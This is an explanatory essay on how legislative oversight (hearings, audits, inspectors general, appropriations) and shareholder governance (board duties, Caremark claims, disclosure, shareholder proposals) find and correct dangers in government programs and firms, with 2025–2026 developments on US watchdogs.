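# Legislative oversight and shareholder governance as ways to hold dangerous technology to account

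## What does accountability for a dangerous technology consist of?

Legislative oversight is the supervision of government agencies by elected representatives, who fund the agencies, question their leaders at hearings and send in auditors. In shareholder governance, a company's owners elect a board of directors to hire and supervise the managers. Owners who dislike the result can vote against the directors, sell their shares or sue. Many of these powers exist to deal with waste, fraud and disobedience, but they also have to deal with physical danger, because agencies and companies build things that can kill people who had no say in the matter, including nuclear weapons, spacecraft, airliners, oil wells and laboratory stocks of live pathogens. Governments and private investors now also fund advanced AI.

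Who oversees a dangerous technology depends largely on who funds it. A taxpayer-funded weapons program answers to a legislature, and an investor-funded firm answers, at least on paper, to its investors. Cases vary in whether the overseer learns of a danger and gets anything changed before somebody is hurt. Comparing them requires a fairly strict definition of "answering to" someone.

### Information, explanation, consequence

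In ordinary use, "accountability" means little more than good behavior. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between someone who acts and someone who oversees. This definition suits cases better because one can check whether it applies. First, the actor has to inform the overseer about its conduct. Second, the overseer can ask questions and demand reasons. Third, the overseer passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

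Any of the steps can fail while the others work. For example, the executive may withhold information that legislators need. In November 1791, a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated General Arthur St. Clair's troops, and a House committee asked for testimony and papers in what is generally considered the first formal congressional investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), President Washington cooperated but also concluded that the executive ought to refuse papers whose disclosure would injure the public. Both the cooperation and the exception became precedents, and the exception matters a good deal where the technology is secret.

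Consequences are harder to define. Bovens treats the possibility of a consequence as essential, since without it the actor is only providing information. The consequence can be informal, such as a call for a minister's resignation or an hour of hostile questions on television. It can also come from a body other than the one that found the fault. Many audit offices, which examine government programs for the legislature, can expose mismanagement and recommend repairs but cannot order them. Parliament has to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Each step takes time, which is scarce when a machine is dangerous. Openness alone is also not enough, because a company or agency can publish a hazard report that no overseer takes up.

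Bovens also describes accountability as retrospective, but adds that it serves prevention as well. It can help prevent catastrophes because the conduct under review can come before the accident. An overseer can ask a manager about a skipped test, perhaps years before the part fails.

### The two chains

Political scientists and economists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The problem is that watching the agent perfectly is impossible or too expensive, so the agent knows things that the principal does not (Magazinnik 2020, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, MIT lecture course). Most people in the two chains are agents to those above them and principals to those below.

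| Chain | Principal | Agent | What the principal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative channel | Voters | Legislators | Re-elect or replace them |
| Legislative channel | Legislature | Agency heads | Write laws, grant or withhold money, hold hearings |
| Legislative channel | Agency heads | Program managers and contractors | Give orders, dismiss staff, end contracts |
| Shareholder channel | Owners | Board of directors | Elect or replace directors, vote on proposals, sue |
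| Shareholder channel | Board of directors | Senior managers | Appoint, pay and dismiss them |
| Shareholder channel | Senior managers | Engineers and plant staff | Give orders, promote, dismiss |

Accountability also depends on people and rules outside these chains of accountability. Audit offices and inspectors general (officials inside US agencies who investigate them and report to both Congress and the agency head) gather facts for the legislature. The US president appoints most agency heads, and so is a rival principal to Congress. On the company side, securities law requires firms with publicly traded shares to report regularly to investors and forbids them to mislead investors about anything material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it.

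Knowledge of a danger usually starts with an engineer or a technician, at the bottom of the table's last column of agents, and can fail to be passed up at any link in the chain. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, show why formal power at the top does not solve this problem. A legislature that can reward and punish an agency has still, in effect, abdicated if it cannot tell the agency's helpful acts from its harmful ones. It can investigate for itself, but this takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. It can ask the agency, whose staff know the answer but may prefer not to share it. Or it can ask an informed outsider, who may have reasons to mislead. A board of directors has the same options and faces the same problems.

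The chains of accountability differ most at the top. People who live beside a government weapons plant are voters, so those in danger are among the principals, though each has only one vote to cover every issue. People who live beside a private refinery usually own none of it. Its shareholders feel an accident through fines, damages and the share price, and in an ordinary corporation they cannot lose more than they invested. Accountability to voters has flaws too. According to research reviewed by Cameron and Gordon (2021) in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, politicians may choose a popular act they know to be useless or harmful when the public can see their actions but the results are slow or obscure. For example, the public can see a launch date but not how thin the safety margin is.

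### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers have limited time, and *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways they can use it. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. The Congressional Research Service gives the yearly budget hearings as an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

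Before 1984 many observers took the shortage of patrols as proof that Congress neglected its duty. McCubbins and Schwartz thought the shortage was rational. As Magazinnik lays it out, their argument assumes that both patrols and alarms are available, that agencies act as agents of Congress, and that members want re-election and therefore seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes a member days of reading and hearings, much of it on matters that trouble no constituent. With an alarm, someone else does the watching, and the member steps in when there is a grievance to fix and a voter who will be grateful. On this argument, because alarms demand so little of members, Congress will not neglect oversight, and the bureaucracy will be answerable. Citing the political scientist Morris Fiorina, Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) likewise argues that voters do not reward the effort of routine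 oversight, whereas responding to an alarm makes headlines.

An alarm is useful only if the overseer can believe it. Lupia and McCubbins modeled an informed party who tells a legislator whether a proposed policy is better or worse, for the legislator, than the existing one. The informed party may lie, but a verifier reveals the truth with probability *v*, and an exposed liar pays a penalty *t*, so the expected cost of lying is *t* × *v*. If the penalty is $10 million and the chance of exposure is 30%, the expected cost is $3 million, and the legislator can rule out only lies that would bring the teller less than that. When a dangerous product is worth billions, many lies could bring in more. In the model, a legislator can also learn more when the person raising the alarm has similar preferences, or when an actor takes visible actions that require some sacrifice. If penalties, verification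 and both of these conditions are absent, and patrols cost too much, delegating a decision means giving up control of it.

Alarms can also fail in other ways. Cameron and Gordon call those who raise them sentinels, and collect evidence that a sentinel's interests shape what the overseer hears. An agency's clients complain when it wrongly refuses them something, but not when it wrongly grants it. By the same logic, a manufacturer that gets a lenient ruling from a safety agency will not report it. A sentinel with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. Agencies can also shape the procedures to suit themselves, an objection that Magazinnik takes from the political scientist Rachel Potter.

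Even when an alarm is believable, a legislator still has to respond to it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars had studied the procedures of control closely but had learned far less about why individual legislators choose to step in. Danger competes with other motives for their attention. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) summarizes research on congressional investigations, which finds that legislators respond to partisan and individual incentives as well as institutional and policy ones.

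Alarms seem well suited to ordinary government business, where a farmer who loses a subsidy knows it at once. They are less suited to rare and catastrophic dangers, because people outside the program may have nothing to complain about until the accident, and if the program is secret they may not know what to look for. The Congressional Research Service's own example of a successful alarm shows the difficulty. In 2014 news outlets and the inspector general for veterans' affairs reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals, and Congress responded with bipartisan investigations and a new law, but veterans had already died while on the waiting lists.

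Companies also use both patrols and alarms. A board patrols when its committees review safety data on a schedule or send internal auditors to a plant, whether or not anyone has complained. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, supports this with a duty of oversight that requires directors to set up a reporting system for central risks and heed its warnings. Shareholder lawsuits work as alarms. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. In a securities class action, investors claim that false or missing disclosures cost them money. Class actions of this kind generally require a loss, so they tend to come late.

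Short sellers can act earlier. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they have a reason to look for bad news while everyone else is content. They also have a reason to exaggerate it. Their bet is a costly action in Lupia and McCubbins's sense, because a short seller who is wrong can lose a lot of money. But a false rumor that lowers the price for a week may earn them as much as a true report.

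### Regulators, victims and whistleblowers

Three other groups turn up in almost every accident history, and it is easy to credit their work to the wrong channel.

Safety regulators, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, can inspect a company, fine it or ground its product. They do so under a statute, on behalf of the public, and the company's owners neither appoint nor direct them. Bovens notes that many overseers, such as courts, are not principals of those they judge, and the same is true of regulators and the firms they oversee. Regulators are, however, agents of the legislature, so if a congressional committee finds that a regulator has been too lenient with a manufacturer, legislative oversight has indirectly reached a private firm.

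Victims who sue want compensation for an injury. They don't need to own shares in the company, and they ordinarily have no case until the injury has happened. Fear of such suits may well make managers more careful, and a large award may push owners to act, but the suits themselves are not part of legislative oversight or shareholder governance. A shareholder suit after the same accident concerns the loss to the company or its investors, which can be a very different amount from the victims' loss.

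Whistleblowers supply information, which is the first step of accountability. An engineer who writes to a senator, a director or a newspaper has no power over the other steps. If a committee then forces a repair, a fair account of the case credits the engineer with finding the danger and the committee with getting it fixed.

### Four dates

Arguments about who "caught" a problem tend to conflate four dates that may be years apart: when insiders learned of the danger, when an overseer first put a warning on record, when somebody reduced the danger, and when the harm occurred.

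Lead time runs from the overseer's first recorded warning to the harm. Response lag runs from the same warning to a change that reduces the danger. If *W* is the date of the warning, *R* the date of the reduction and *H* the date of the harm, then

lead time = *H* − *W*, and response lag = *R* − *W*.

The overseer caught the problem in time only if the response lag was shorter than the lead time. A reduction requires a change in the hardware, the procedure or people's exposure, and there should be some evidence that the warning contributed to that change. A promise to fix something does not count, nor does an agency's formal agreement with an auditor's recommendation.

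In a hypothetical case, a government agency and a company run identical chemical plants. Each plant has a relief valve that will stick and release toxic gas in March 2013 unless someone replaces it. Engineers at both plants note the fault in January 2010. An audit office warns the legislature about the state plant in January 2012, and the agency replaces the valve in July 2013. The lead time is 14 months but the response lag is 18, so the repair comes four months after the gas injures workers. At the private plant, the fault first appears in a board committee's minutes in October 2012, and managers replace the valve that December. The lead time is only five months, but the response lag is two, so the repair comes before the valve sticks.

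The auditors warned nine months before the directors did, but the repair that followed the auditors' warning was too slow to finish in time. Anyone who compared only the dates of the warnings would have wrongly concluded that the auditors did better. The delay before the warning also matters. For two years the state's engineers knew of the danger and its auditors did not. If the audit report had come out five months sooner, even the slow repair would have been finished in time.

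### Hindsight and selection

Real cases don't have such clear dates, and the date of the warning is the easiest to get wrong. After an accident, investigators read old files already knowing what failed. A sentence in an old audit about "weaknesses in maintenance" can look like a forecast that a particular valve would fail, so they date the warning three years earlier. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it.

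A reasonable way to guard against hindsight is to ask what a reader at the time could have done with the document. A reader told that a particular valve stuck in cold weather could have replaced it, while one told that management should strengthen its safety culture could have agreed without changing anything. The number of other warnings also matters, because an auditor who lists forty concerns, one of which comes true, deserves less credit for foresight than one who lists two, and the managers who ignored the longer list deserve a little more sympathy. Vague warnings may still justify a closer look, but they are poor starting points for measuring lead time.

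The choice of cases also distorts the picture. Accidents lead to commissions, court records and books, while a successful repair leaves only a closed work order. Anyone who studies only disasters will therefore conclude that overseers always fail, because they have left out most of the occasions on which overseers might have succeeded. The remedy is to look for dull cases, in which a warning led to a change and then nothing happened. These cases have their own weakness. The invented valve was certain to fail in March 2013, but a real one might have lasted another thirty years, so nobody can be sure when the harm would have occurred or whether it would have occurred at all.

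The public record is also less complete for corporate boards than for government auditors. Auditors publish much of their work, except on classified programs, whereas board minutes stay private and often become public only when somebody sues, usually after something has gone wrong. Counting the published cases in which each group caught a problem will therefore probably understate what directors have done compared with auditors, by an unknown amount.

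## How can a legislature find and stop a danger in a state program?

Congress can end a dangerous program by refusing to fund it, but its members seldom know enough about the danger to do so. The staff, auditors and inspectors who do know usually cannot order anyone to fix it. Most of the tools below help mainly with either finding a danger or stopping it.

### Law and money

An authorization act creates a program and sets its limits. Congress can use one to require a test before a weapon enters service, cap the number built or ban an activity. An appropriation then grants the money, usually a year at a time, so managers have to return and explain what they plan to build and when. Members learn a good deal from these explanations, but most of the information comes from people seeking the money.

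Congress can also withhold part of an appropriation until the agency meets a condition, such as an outside review of a hazard. It did this with construction money for a livestock-disease laboratory in Kansas. This works best before anything dangerous exists, when a delay sets back the agency's schedule but harms nobody. At a working plant, withholding money could make the plant less safe, because the same money may also pay for guards and maintenance.

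Congress can stop work by withholding money, but to get a repair done, it has to vote the funds and the executive has to spend them. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 forbids a president to cancel these funds unless Congress agrees. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, reports that in September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found President Trump's cancellation of $810 million illegal. Trump had used a "pocket rescission", in which the president proposes a cut so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress answers. A president could cancel funding for a safety upgrade in the same way.

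### Hearings and subpoenas

At an oversight hearing, a committee questions officials, usually in public, and can call outside witnesses who contradict them. The committee cannot give the agency orders. It influences the agency by embarrassing officials and by raising the possibility that Congress will change the law or cut the budget.

*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) describes a hearing that seems to have worked. In 2000, after failed Firestone tires had killed more than a hundred people, Congress told the road-safety regulator to build a system for collecting accident claims from manufacturers. An inspector general criticized the regulator's delay in January 2002, and a House subcommittee did the same at a public hearing in February. The first phase of the system was ready nine months later, and the regulator issued its first recall based on the data in 2004. Members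 at the same hearing also complained about a late rule on tire-pressure warnings, with less success. The regulator published a weak rule, an appeals court struck it down, and staff were still writing a replacement in September 2004.

A longer investigation can end in a new law. According to the Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators*, a group of senators found that the contractor running the national organ-transplant network had let usable organs go to waste. A 2023 law adopted many of their recommendations, including more competition for the contract.

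If officials refuse to testify or hand over papers, the committee can issue a subpoena, which legally orders them to comply. If they still refuse, the House or Senate can hold them in contempt, but a prosecutor who works for the president decides whether to bring charges. The committee can also go to court, which is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. At the hypothetical state chemical plant, the gas release came 14 months after the auditors' warning, so a dispute that long would have ended too late to prevent it.

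### Do agencies change after a hearing?

Agencies fix some problems without any hearing, so a fix that follows a hearing is weak evidence that the hearing caused it. Feinstein therefore collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012, taken from inspector general reports, GAO lists of management challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. For each criticism, Feinstein recorded whether a committee held a hearing on that agency and subject within 12 months, and whether the criticism appeared again in the 12 months after that. Feinstein then matched each of the 5,202 criticisms that led to a hearing with one that did not. The two criticisms in each pair came from the same two-year Congress, concerned the same subject, and were as similar as possible on nine other measures, including press attention and the political distance between agency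 and committee.

Criticisms recurred 33.3% of the time after a hearing and 40.9% without one, a relative reduction of 18.5%, or about 47 fewer recurring problems a year. For the most politically charged subjects, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no reduction.

Matching can only balance what a researcher can measure, and Feinstein concedes that the data leave out donors' interests and legislators' pet causes. If committees tend to choose problems that agencies were already about to fix, the study overstates the effect of hearings. It may also understate the effect, because fear of a hearing can lead an agency to correct a fault before anyone schedules one. For physical dangers, the outcome measure is a bigger problem. It gives a late form the same weight as a leaking tank, and it counts a problem as gone when the four sources stop mentioning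 it, whether or not anybody has changed the hardware.

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines whether hearings reduce improper payments, which are payments that agencies should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Agencies measure these in dollars, and both parties want fewer of them, so Congress's goal is clear. The study compared agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with those whose officials had not, using data from 2000 to 2021. After a hearing, the share of payments that were improper fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and 0.17 for individual programs. These changes are small compared with the average rate, which was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021. An alternative method, which avoids a possible bias from hearings taking place at different times, gave imprecise results and no sign of a substantial effect.

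The measured rate also tended to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because officials had started looking harder for errors. Similarly, a laboratory that begins to report its near misses honestly could look more dangerous for a while, and a committee that punishes it for this will get fewer reports.

Hearings probably help, but modestly and slowly. A single faulty valve may be easier to fix than a payment system with thousands of users, and neither study can show how much difference that makes.

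### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has about 3,000 employees and examines programs when members of Congress request it, when a statute requires it, or on its own initiative. Its auditors can compare a program's schedule with its test results year after year, which few members have time to do. Agencies don't have to follow GAO's recommendations, but an agency's head must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them.

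In the years before 2025, GAO typically counted 70% to 80% of its recommendations as implemented within four years. This is a respectable rate for advice that agencies don't have to follow, although auditors may avoid recommending what an agency is sure to refuse. Four years is also a long time to leave a hazard in place, and a bookkeeping change counts as much toward the rate as a reactor repair.

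The scandal over veterans' hospitals shows that an early audit can have little effect. The Brookings scholar Elaine Kamarck points out that GAO reported serious problems with scheduling and backlogs at the Veterans Health Administration in March 2013, a year before the news coverage that moved Congress to act. The warning may have been easy to miss because some of its firmest figures were for the time taken to process a benefits claim, which had risen from 161 days to 260 in three years, rather than the wait to see a doctor.

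The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires inspectors general to report to Congress at least twice a year, although they work under the general supervision of the agency head. The head usually cannot stop an audit, but the secretary of defense can on national-security grounds and must then tell Congress. Inspectors general can search files that a committee may not know exist, and they take complaints from staff, whom whistleblower law is supposed to protect.

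The Act also provides a faster way to report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The inspector general reports the problem immediately to the agency head, who has seven days to send the report to Congress with any comments. Inspectors general rarely use this "seven-day letter," perhaps because the threat of it is often enough. Even after Congress receives the warning, fixing the problem is up to the agency unless Congress forces it to act.

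### Safety boards and civilian control

Congress can also create a permanent board of experts to watch a particular hazard. Board members can follow the same plant or spacecraft for years, while committee staff change jobs and audit teams move on to other subjects. NASA's safety panel and the board that monitors defense nuclear sites can advise but not command. A statute can strengthen such advice by requiring the agency head to accept or reject it publicly, with reasons, so that Congress learns of any refusal. But a president who dislikes a board can leave its seats empty.

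Under civilian control of the military, the president commands the armed forces, a civilian secretary runs the Defense Department, and Congress sets the size of the forces and pays for their weapons. A former officer must normally wait at least seven years before becoming secretary, though Congress has waived the rule three times. These arrangements let civilians refuse a weapon that the generals want, though sometimes the civilians are the ones in a hurry. The arrangements are less help in finding a fault, because the secretary usually hears about it from the officers and contractors who run the program. The Senate Armed Services Committee tries to get around this by asking nominees for senior commands to promise to give it their personal views, even when these differ from the administration's.

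### The British version

In the United Kingdom, the National Audit Office examines departments' spending, and the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons questions officials about the auditors' findings. An opposition member chairs the committee, so the governing party cannot suppress an embarrassing report as easily as an American majority party can. The main witness is usually the department's top civil servant, who is personally accountable for the spending and can demand a written order from the minister before paying for something wasteful or unworkable. The government normally replies to the committee's recommendations within about two months and may reject them.

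The auditors are not allowed to question the merits of a policy and mostly look for poor value for money, so they tend to find dangers while examining costs. In 2019 they reported that the navy had retired 20 nuclear submarines since 1980 and had not finished dismantling any.

### Why members neglect the work

A weapons plant or a space center may employ thousands of people in one district, which gives the district's member of Congress good reason to seek a seat on the committee that oversees it. Feinstein argues that this self-selection makes committees unrepresentative of Congress, and that unrepresentative committees deliberately avoid some hearings. A committee can expose a problem, but only the full Congress can pass a law in response, and the committee may dislike that law. Members who want to protect a plant may therefore prefer not to draw attention to its leaks.

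Committees' attention also depends on how Congress designed the agency. Feinstein (2019), in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence*, found that committees pay more attention to agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation. A hazardous program may get less attention if it is several layers down in a large department, under a manager no senator has questioned.

Routine oversight earns legislators few votes, and short terms weaken that reward further. House members face voters every two years, but corrosion might take 15 years to cause a leak.

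Party loyalty is another obstacle. Kamarck cites research showing that oversight increases when different parties hold Congress and the presidency, and again in the first years after one party takes both, when committees target the previous president's policies. A program with a slow technical fault may get little scrutiny for several years because the president's party runs the committees. The total number of oversight hearings also fell, from 782 in the first six months of 1983 to 287 in the same months of 1997, excluding those held by appropriations committees.

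In *Congressional Incentives and the Admin State*, Menashi argues instead that members have reasons to favor oversight over writing laws. Both accounts can be true, because members can hold too many hearings that make headlines and still do too little routine checking.

Even willing members need help with technical subjects. When Kamarck wrote in 2016, members' own offices had about 7,200 staff, more than half of them in the home districts, to oversee a government of some 2.7 million civilians and nearly 1.5 million military personnel. The median pay of House legislative assistants had fallen 13% in four years, and experienced staff often left for better-paid jobs with outside groups. House committees had lost about 800 staff between 1994 and 1995, after Republicans won the House on a promise to cut committee staff by a third.

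The new majority also stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The office had about 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year and wrote reports for committees on subjects such as missile defense and nuclear waste. For more than two decades Congress had no full replacement, and a committee that doubted an agency's engineers had fewer independent engineers to consult. Since 2019, a dedicated science and technology team at GAO has done some of the same work.

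### The condition of the watchdogs in late 2026

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those for the Defense, Energy and Transportation departments. A president may remove an inspector general, but by law must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. Trump gave no notice, and the only explanation in the emails was "changing priorities". Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

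In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026). The 1978 Act never protected inspectors general from being fired without cause, so the ruling does not directly settle whether the notice rule stands, but it probably makes any limit on removal harder to defend. Audits have continued under acting officials and career staff. However, an inspector general considering a seven-day letter about a program the president favors now has to weigh how soon they might be fired.

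In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half, from about $812 million to $415 million, but Congress held it level for fiscal 2026. GAO has had more trouble keeping its access to agency records. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examined the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump initiative whose teams had sought broad access to agencies' computer systems. The auditors reviewed six agencies but could not establish how much access the teams had gained or whether they had followed security rules. The agencies had withheld records, and two disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026).

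The Agriculture Department likewise ignored several requests for data to justify its plan to relocate workers, according to *Plan to relocate USDA workers, including in Beltsville, called into question* (Chu, 2026). The secretary, Brooke Rollins, called the review "veiled partisan shenanigans", according to *Planning behind USDA employee relocations ‘unknown,’ after agency chief rebuffs watchdog’s review* (Heckman, 2026). Neither dispute was about a physical hazard, but auditors would need the same cooperation to examine one, for example at the livestock-disease laboratory the department runs in Kansas.

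GAO can sue for records, and the 1974 Act lets its head, the comptroller general, sue to release money that a president is withholding. How forcefully GAO uses these powers therefore depends on who holds the post. The term is 15 years, longer than any president can serve. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and an acting head has served since. By law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president. Earlier commissions spent months or years on interviews, and Bill Clinton's eventual choice was on both parties' lists. This time Republican leaders skipped the process, as Krawzak reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (2026).

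On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, which has repeatedly clashed with GAO over withheld funds. Ueland promised to oversee the administration and told senators, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). This convinced John Curtis, a Republican senator who had thought the nomination too partisan, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

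That did not satisfy Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican. After a committee approved Ueland, Tillis kept the nomination out of a group vote on the Senate floor, and said on December 2 that he would keep blocking it because the White House had bypassed the commission (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). If the Senate does not confirm Ueland before this Congress ends in early January, the nomination lapses. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has said a Democratic majority would return to a bipartisan process (Heckman, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, 2026).

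## How can owners and investors find and stop a danger in a firm?

A company's board can close a dangerous plant on the day it learns of the danger because, unlike a congressional committee, it needs nobody else's vote or money. But directors often don't learn of the danger, and the owners who elect them may stand to lose much less from an accident than the plant's neighbors do. Owners who aren't on the board have weaker tools, and legal changes in 2025 and 2026 have weakened several of them further.

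### The board and its committees

Most directors are outsiders who meet several times a year, so they leave detailed oversight to committees. Stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee, which oversees the accounts. No general rule requires a safety committee, though many firms with hazardous plants have one. Members of a safety committee can question the plant manager directly or hire their own engineers.

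Most of what directors read comes from the managers they supervise. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. Under the business judgment rule, its courts also generally won't second-guess an informed decision by directors who had no personal stake in it. Directors who hear about a sticking valve at a plant, discuss it and put off the repair for a year would probably be safe in court, even if the valve failed in the meantime. Few people would agree to run a risky business without this protection, but it means judges examine whether directors paid attention rather than whether the plant was safe.

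Some companies have a dominant owner. Founders, for example, often keep shares with extra votes, which can let them elect the whole board while owning a minority of the stock. A dominant owner can have a danger fixed quickly or refuse to fix it, and the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

### The duty of oversight

The business judgment rule protects only decisions, so it does not protect directors who never ask about a danger. Delaware's duty of oversight applies to them. The duty began with a lawsuit over Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the problem. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system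 for reporting serious problems to it.

Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and ignoring the red flags it produces. Either way, as Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains, the plaintiff must show bad faith, for example that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs. Showing that a reporting system worked badly is not enough. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many do, but not for bad faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes Delaware judges' description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

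In 2019, *Marchand v. Barnhill* showed that such a claim could at least survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people. It had to recall all its products, shut every plant and lay off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued and a lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

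The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received positive tests for listeria before the outbreak, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of the results. The directors answered that the company had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed them on operations in general. The court did not think this was enough, because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and the board itself has to make an effort to monitor it.

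The ruling came four years after the deaths and decided only that the case could go on. The parties later settled. The ruling could prevent accidents only at other companies, where lawyers now advise boards to put their main hazard on the agenda and record the discussion. This gives engineers' warnings a way to reach the board, though directors may also hold the discussion just to have it in the minutes. In 2021, Shearman reports, a Delaware judge let shareholders pursue a similar claim against Boeing's directors.

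Blue Bell's owners had good financial reasons to want clean ice cream. To survive, the company had to raise money on terms that heavily diluted existing stakes, according to Mondaq (2019). Despite this risk, the directors apparently never asked for the test results.

### Records and derivative suits

The Blue Bell shareholder could describe the minutes because Delaware law lets shareholders inspect company records. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and some credible evidence of it. That evidence usually comes from an accident or a prosecution, so most inspections for wrongdoing happen after the harm. Companies often resist, and a dispute can take months in court.

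The next step is a derivative suit, and many of these fail before any witness testifies. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue, and it seldom wants to sue its own members. To sue without the board's approval, the shareholder must persuade a judge that at least half the directors could not be impartial about the decision, perhaps because they face a real threat of personal liability. At Blue Bell, one of the directors whose impartiality was disputed owed a long career to the chief executive's family.

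The shareholder must also support these claims with specific facts before they can demand emails and testimony. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* calls this standard high but not impossible to meet. If the suit succeeds, the company receives the money, often from an insurer. Some settlements also require reforms, such as a new safety committee, which are about the closest a derivative suit comes to fixing the problem.

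### What companies have to tell investors

Publicly traded companies file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, but they don't have to disclose everything material. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main provision against misleading statements, though they can sue over a half-truth. A company that has never mentioned its relief valves may therefore escape such a suit, but it is much more exposed to one if it boasts of their reliability while hiding failed tests.

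Whether a possible accident is material depends on its probability and magnitude, under the test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose a $10 billion company has a 1-in-50 chance of a fire that would cost it $2 billion, an expected loss of $40 million. It also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a gas release that would make its shares worthless, an expected loss to shareholders of $10 million. To an investor, the fire looks four times as important, even if the release would kill thousands of people. Courts don't apply this arithmetic mechanically or set a cutoff, but they measure magnitude by the effect on the company and its investors.

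Disclosures can also be too vague to help investors. Companies routinely list dozens of accidents that might happen to them, but investors learn little from these lists about which failures are likely.

Investors in a securities class action must show a loss, normally a fall in the share price when the truth comes out. Suppose an investor pays $50 a share while a company conceals failed safety tests, and the price drops to $35 after an explosion reveals them. The investor can claim whatever part of the $15 loss the concealment caused. If there is no explosion and the tests stay secret, the price doesn't fall and investors normally have no case.

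The threat of these suits probably makes managers more candid, because the sums are large. *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, puts class-action settlements in 2024 at $3.7 billion, compared with $345 million recovered through SEC enforcement. But the company or its insurer usually pays, so much of the money moves from current shareholders to people who bought at the wrong time, and the managers who hid the tests often pay nothing.

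### Voting and selling

Shareholders vote on directors at the annual meeting, but usually only on the board's candidates. An investor can nominate rivals and campaign for them, but this is expensive. A shareholder proposal is much cheaper. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, someone who has held at least $2,000 of stock for three years can have the company include a proposal of up to 500 words in the materials it sends to voters. The proposal might ask for a public report on relief valves.

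Most shareholder proposals are only requests, but Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, points out that companies can still feel pressure to take them seriously because directors who ignore a large vote may lose support at the next election. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, calls proposals a low-cost early-warning system and cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% gain in the share price. That research is about how companies govern themselves, so it is weak evidence that proposals find physical dangers.

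Shareholder proposals are also slow. They are due roughly five months before the annual meeting, so an investor who learns of a danger just after the deadline may wait almost a year and a half for a vote. At the hypothetical private chemical plant, the lead time was five months.

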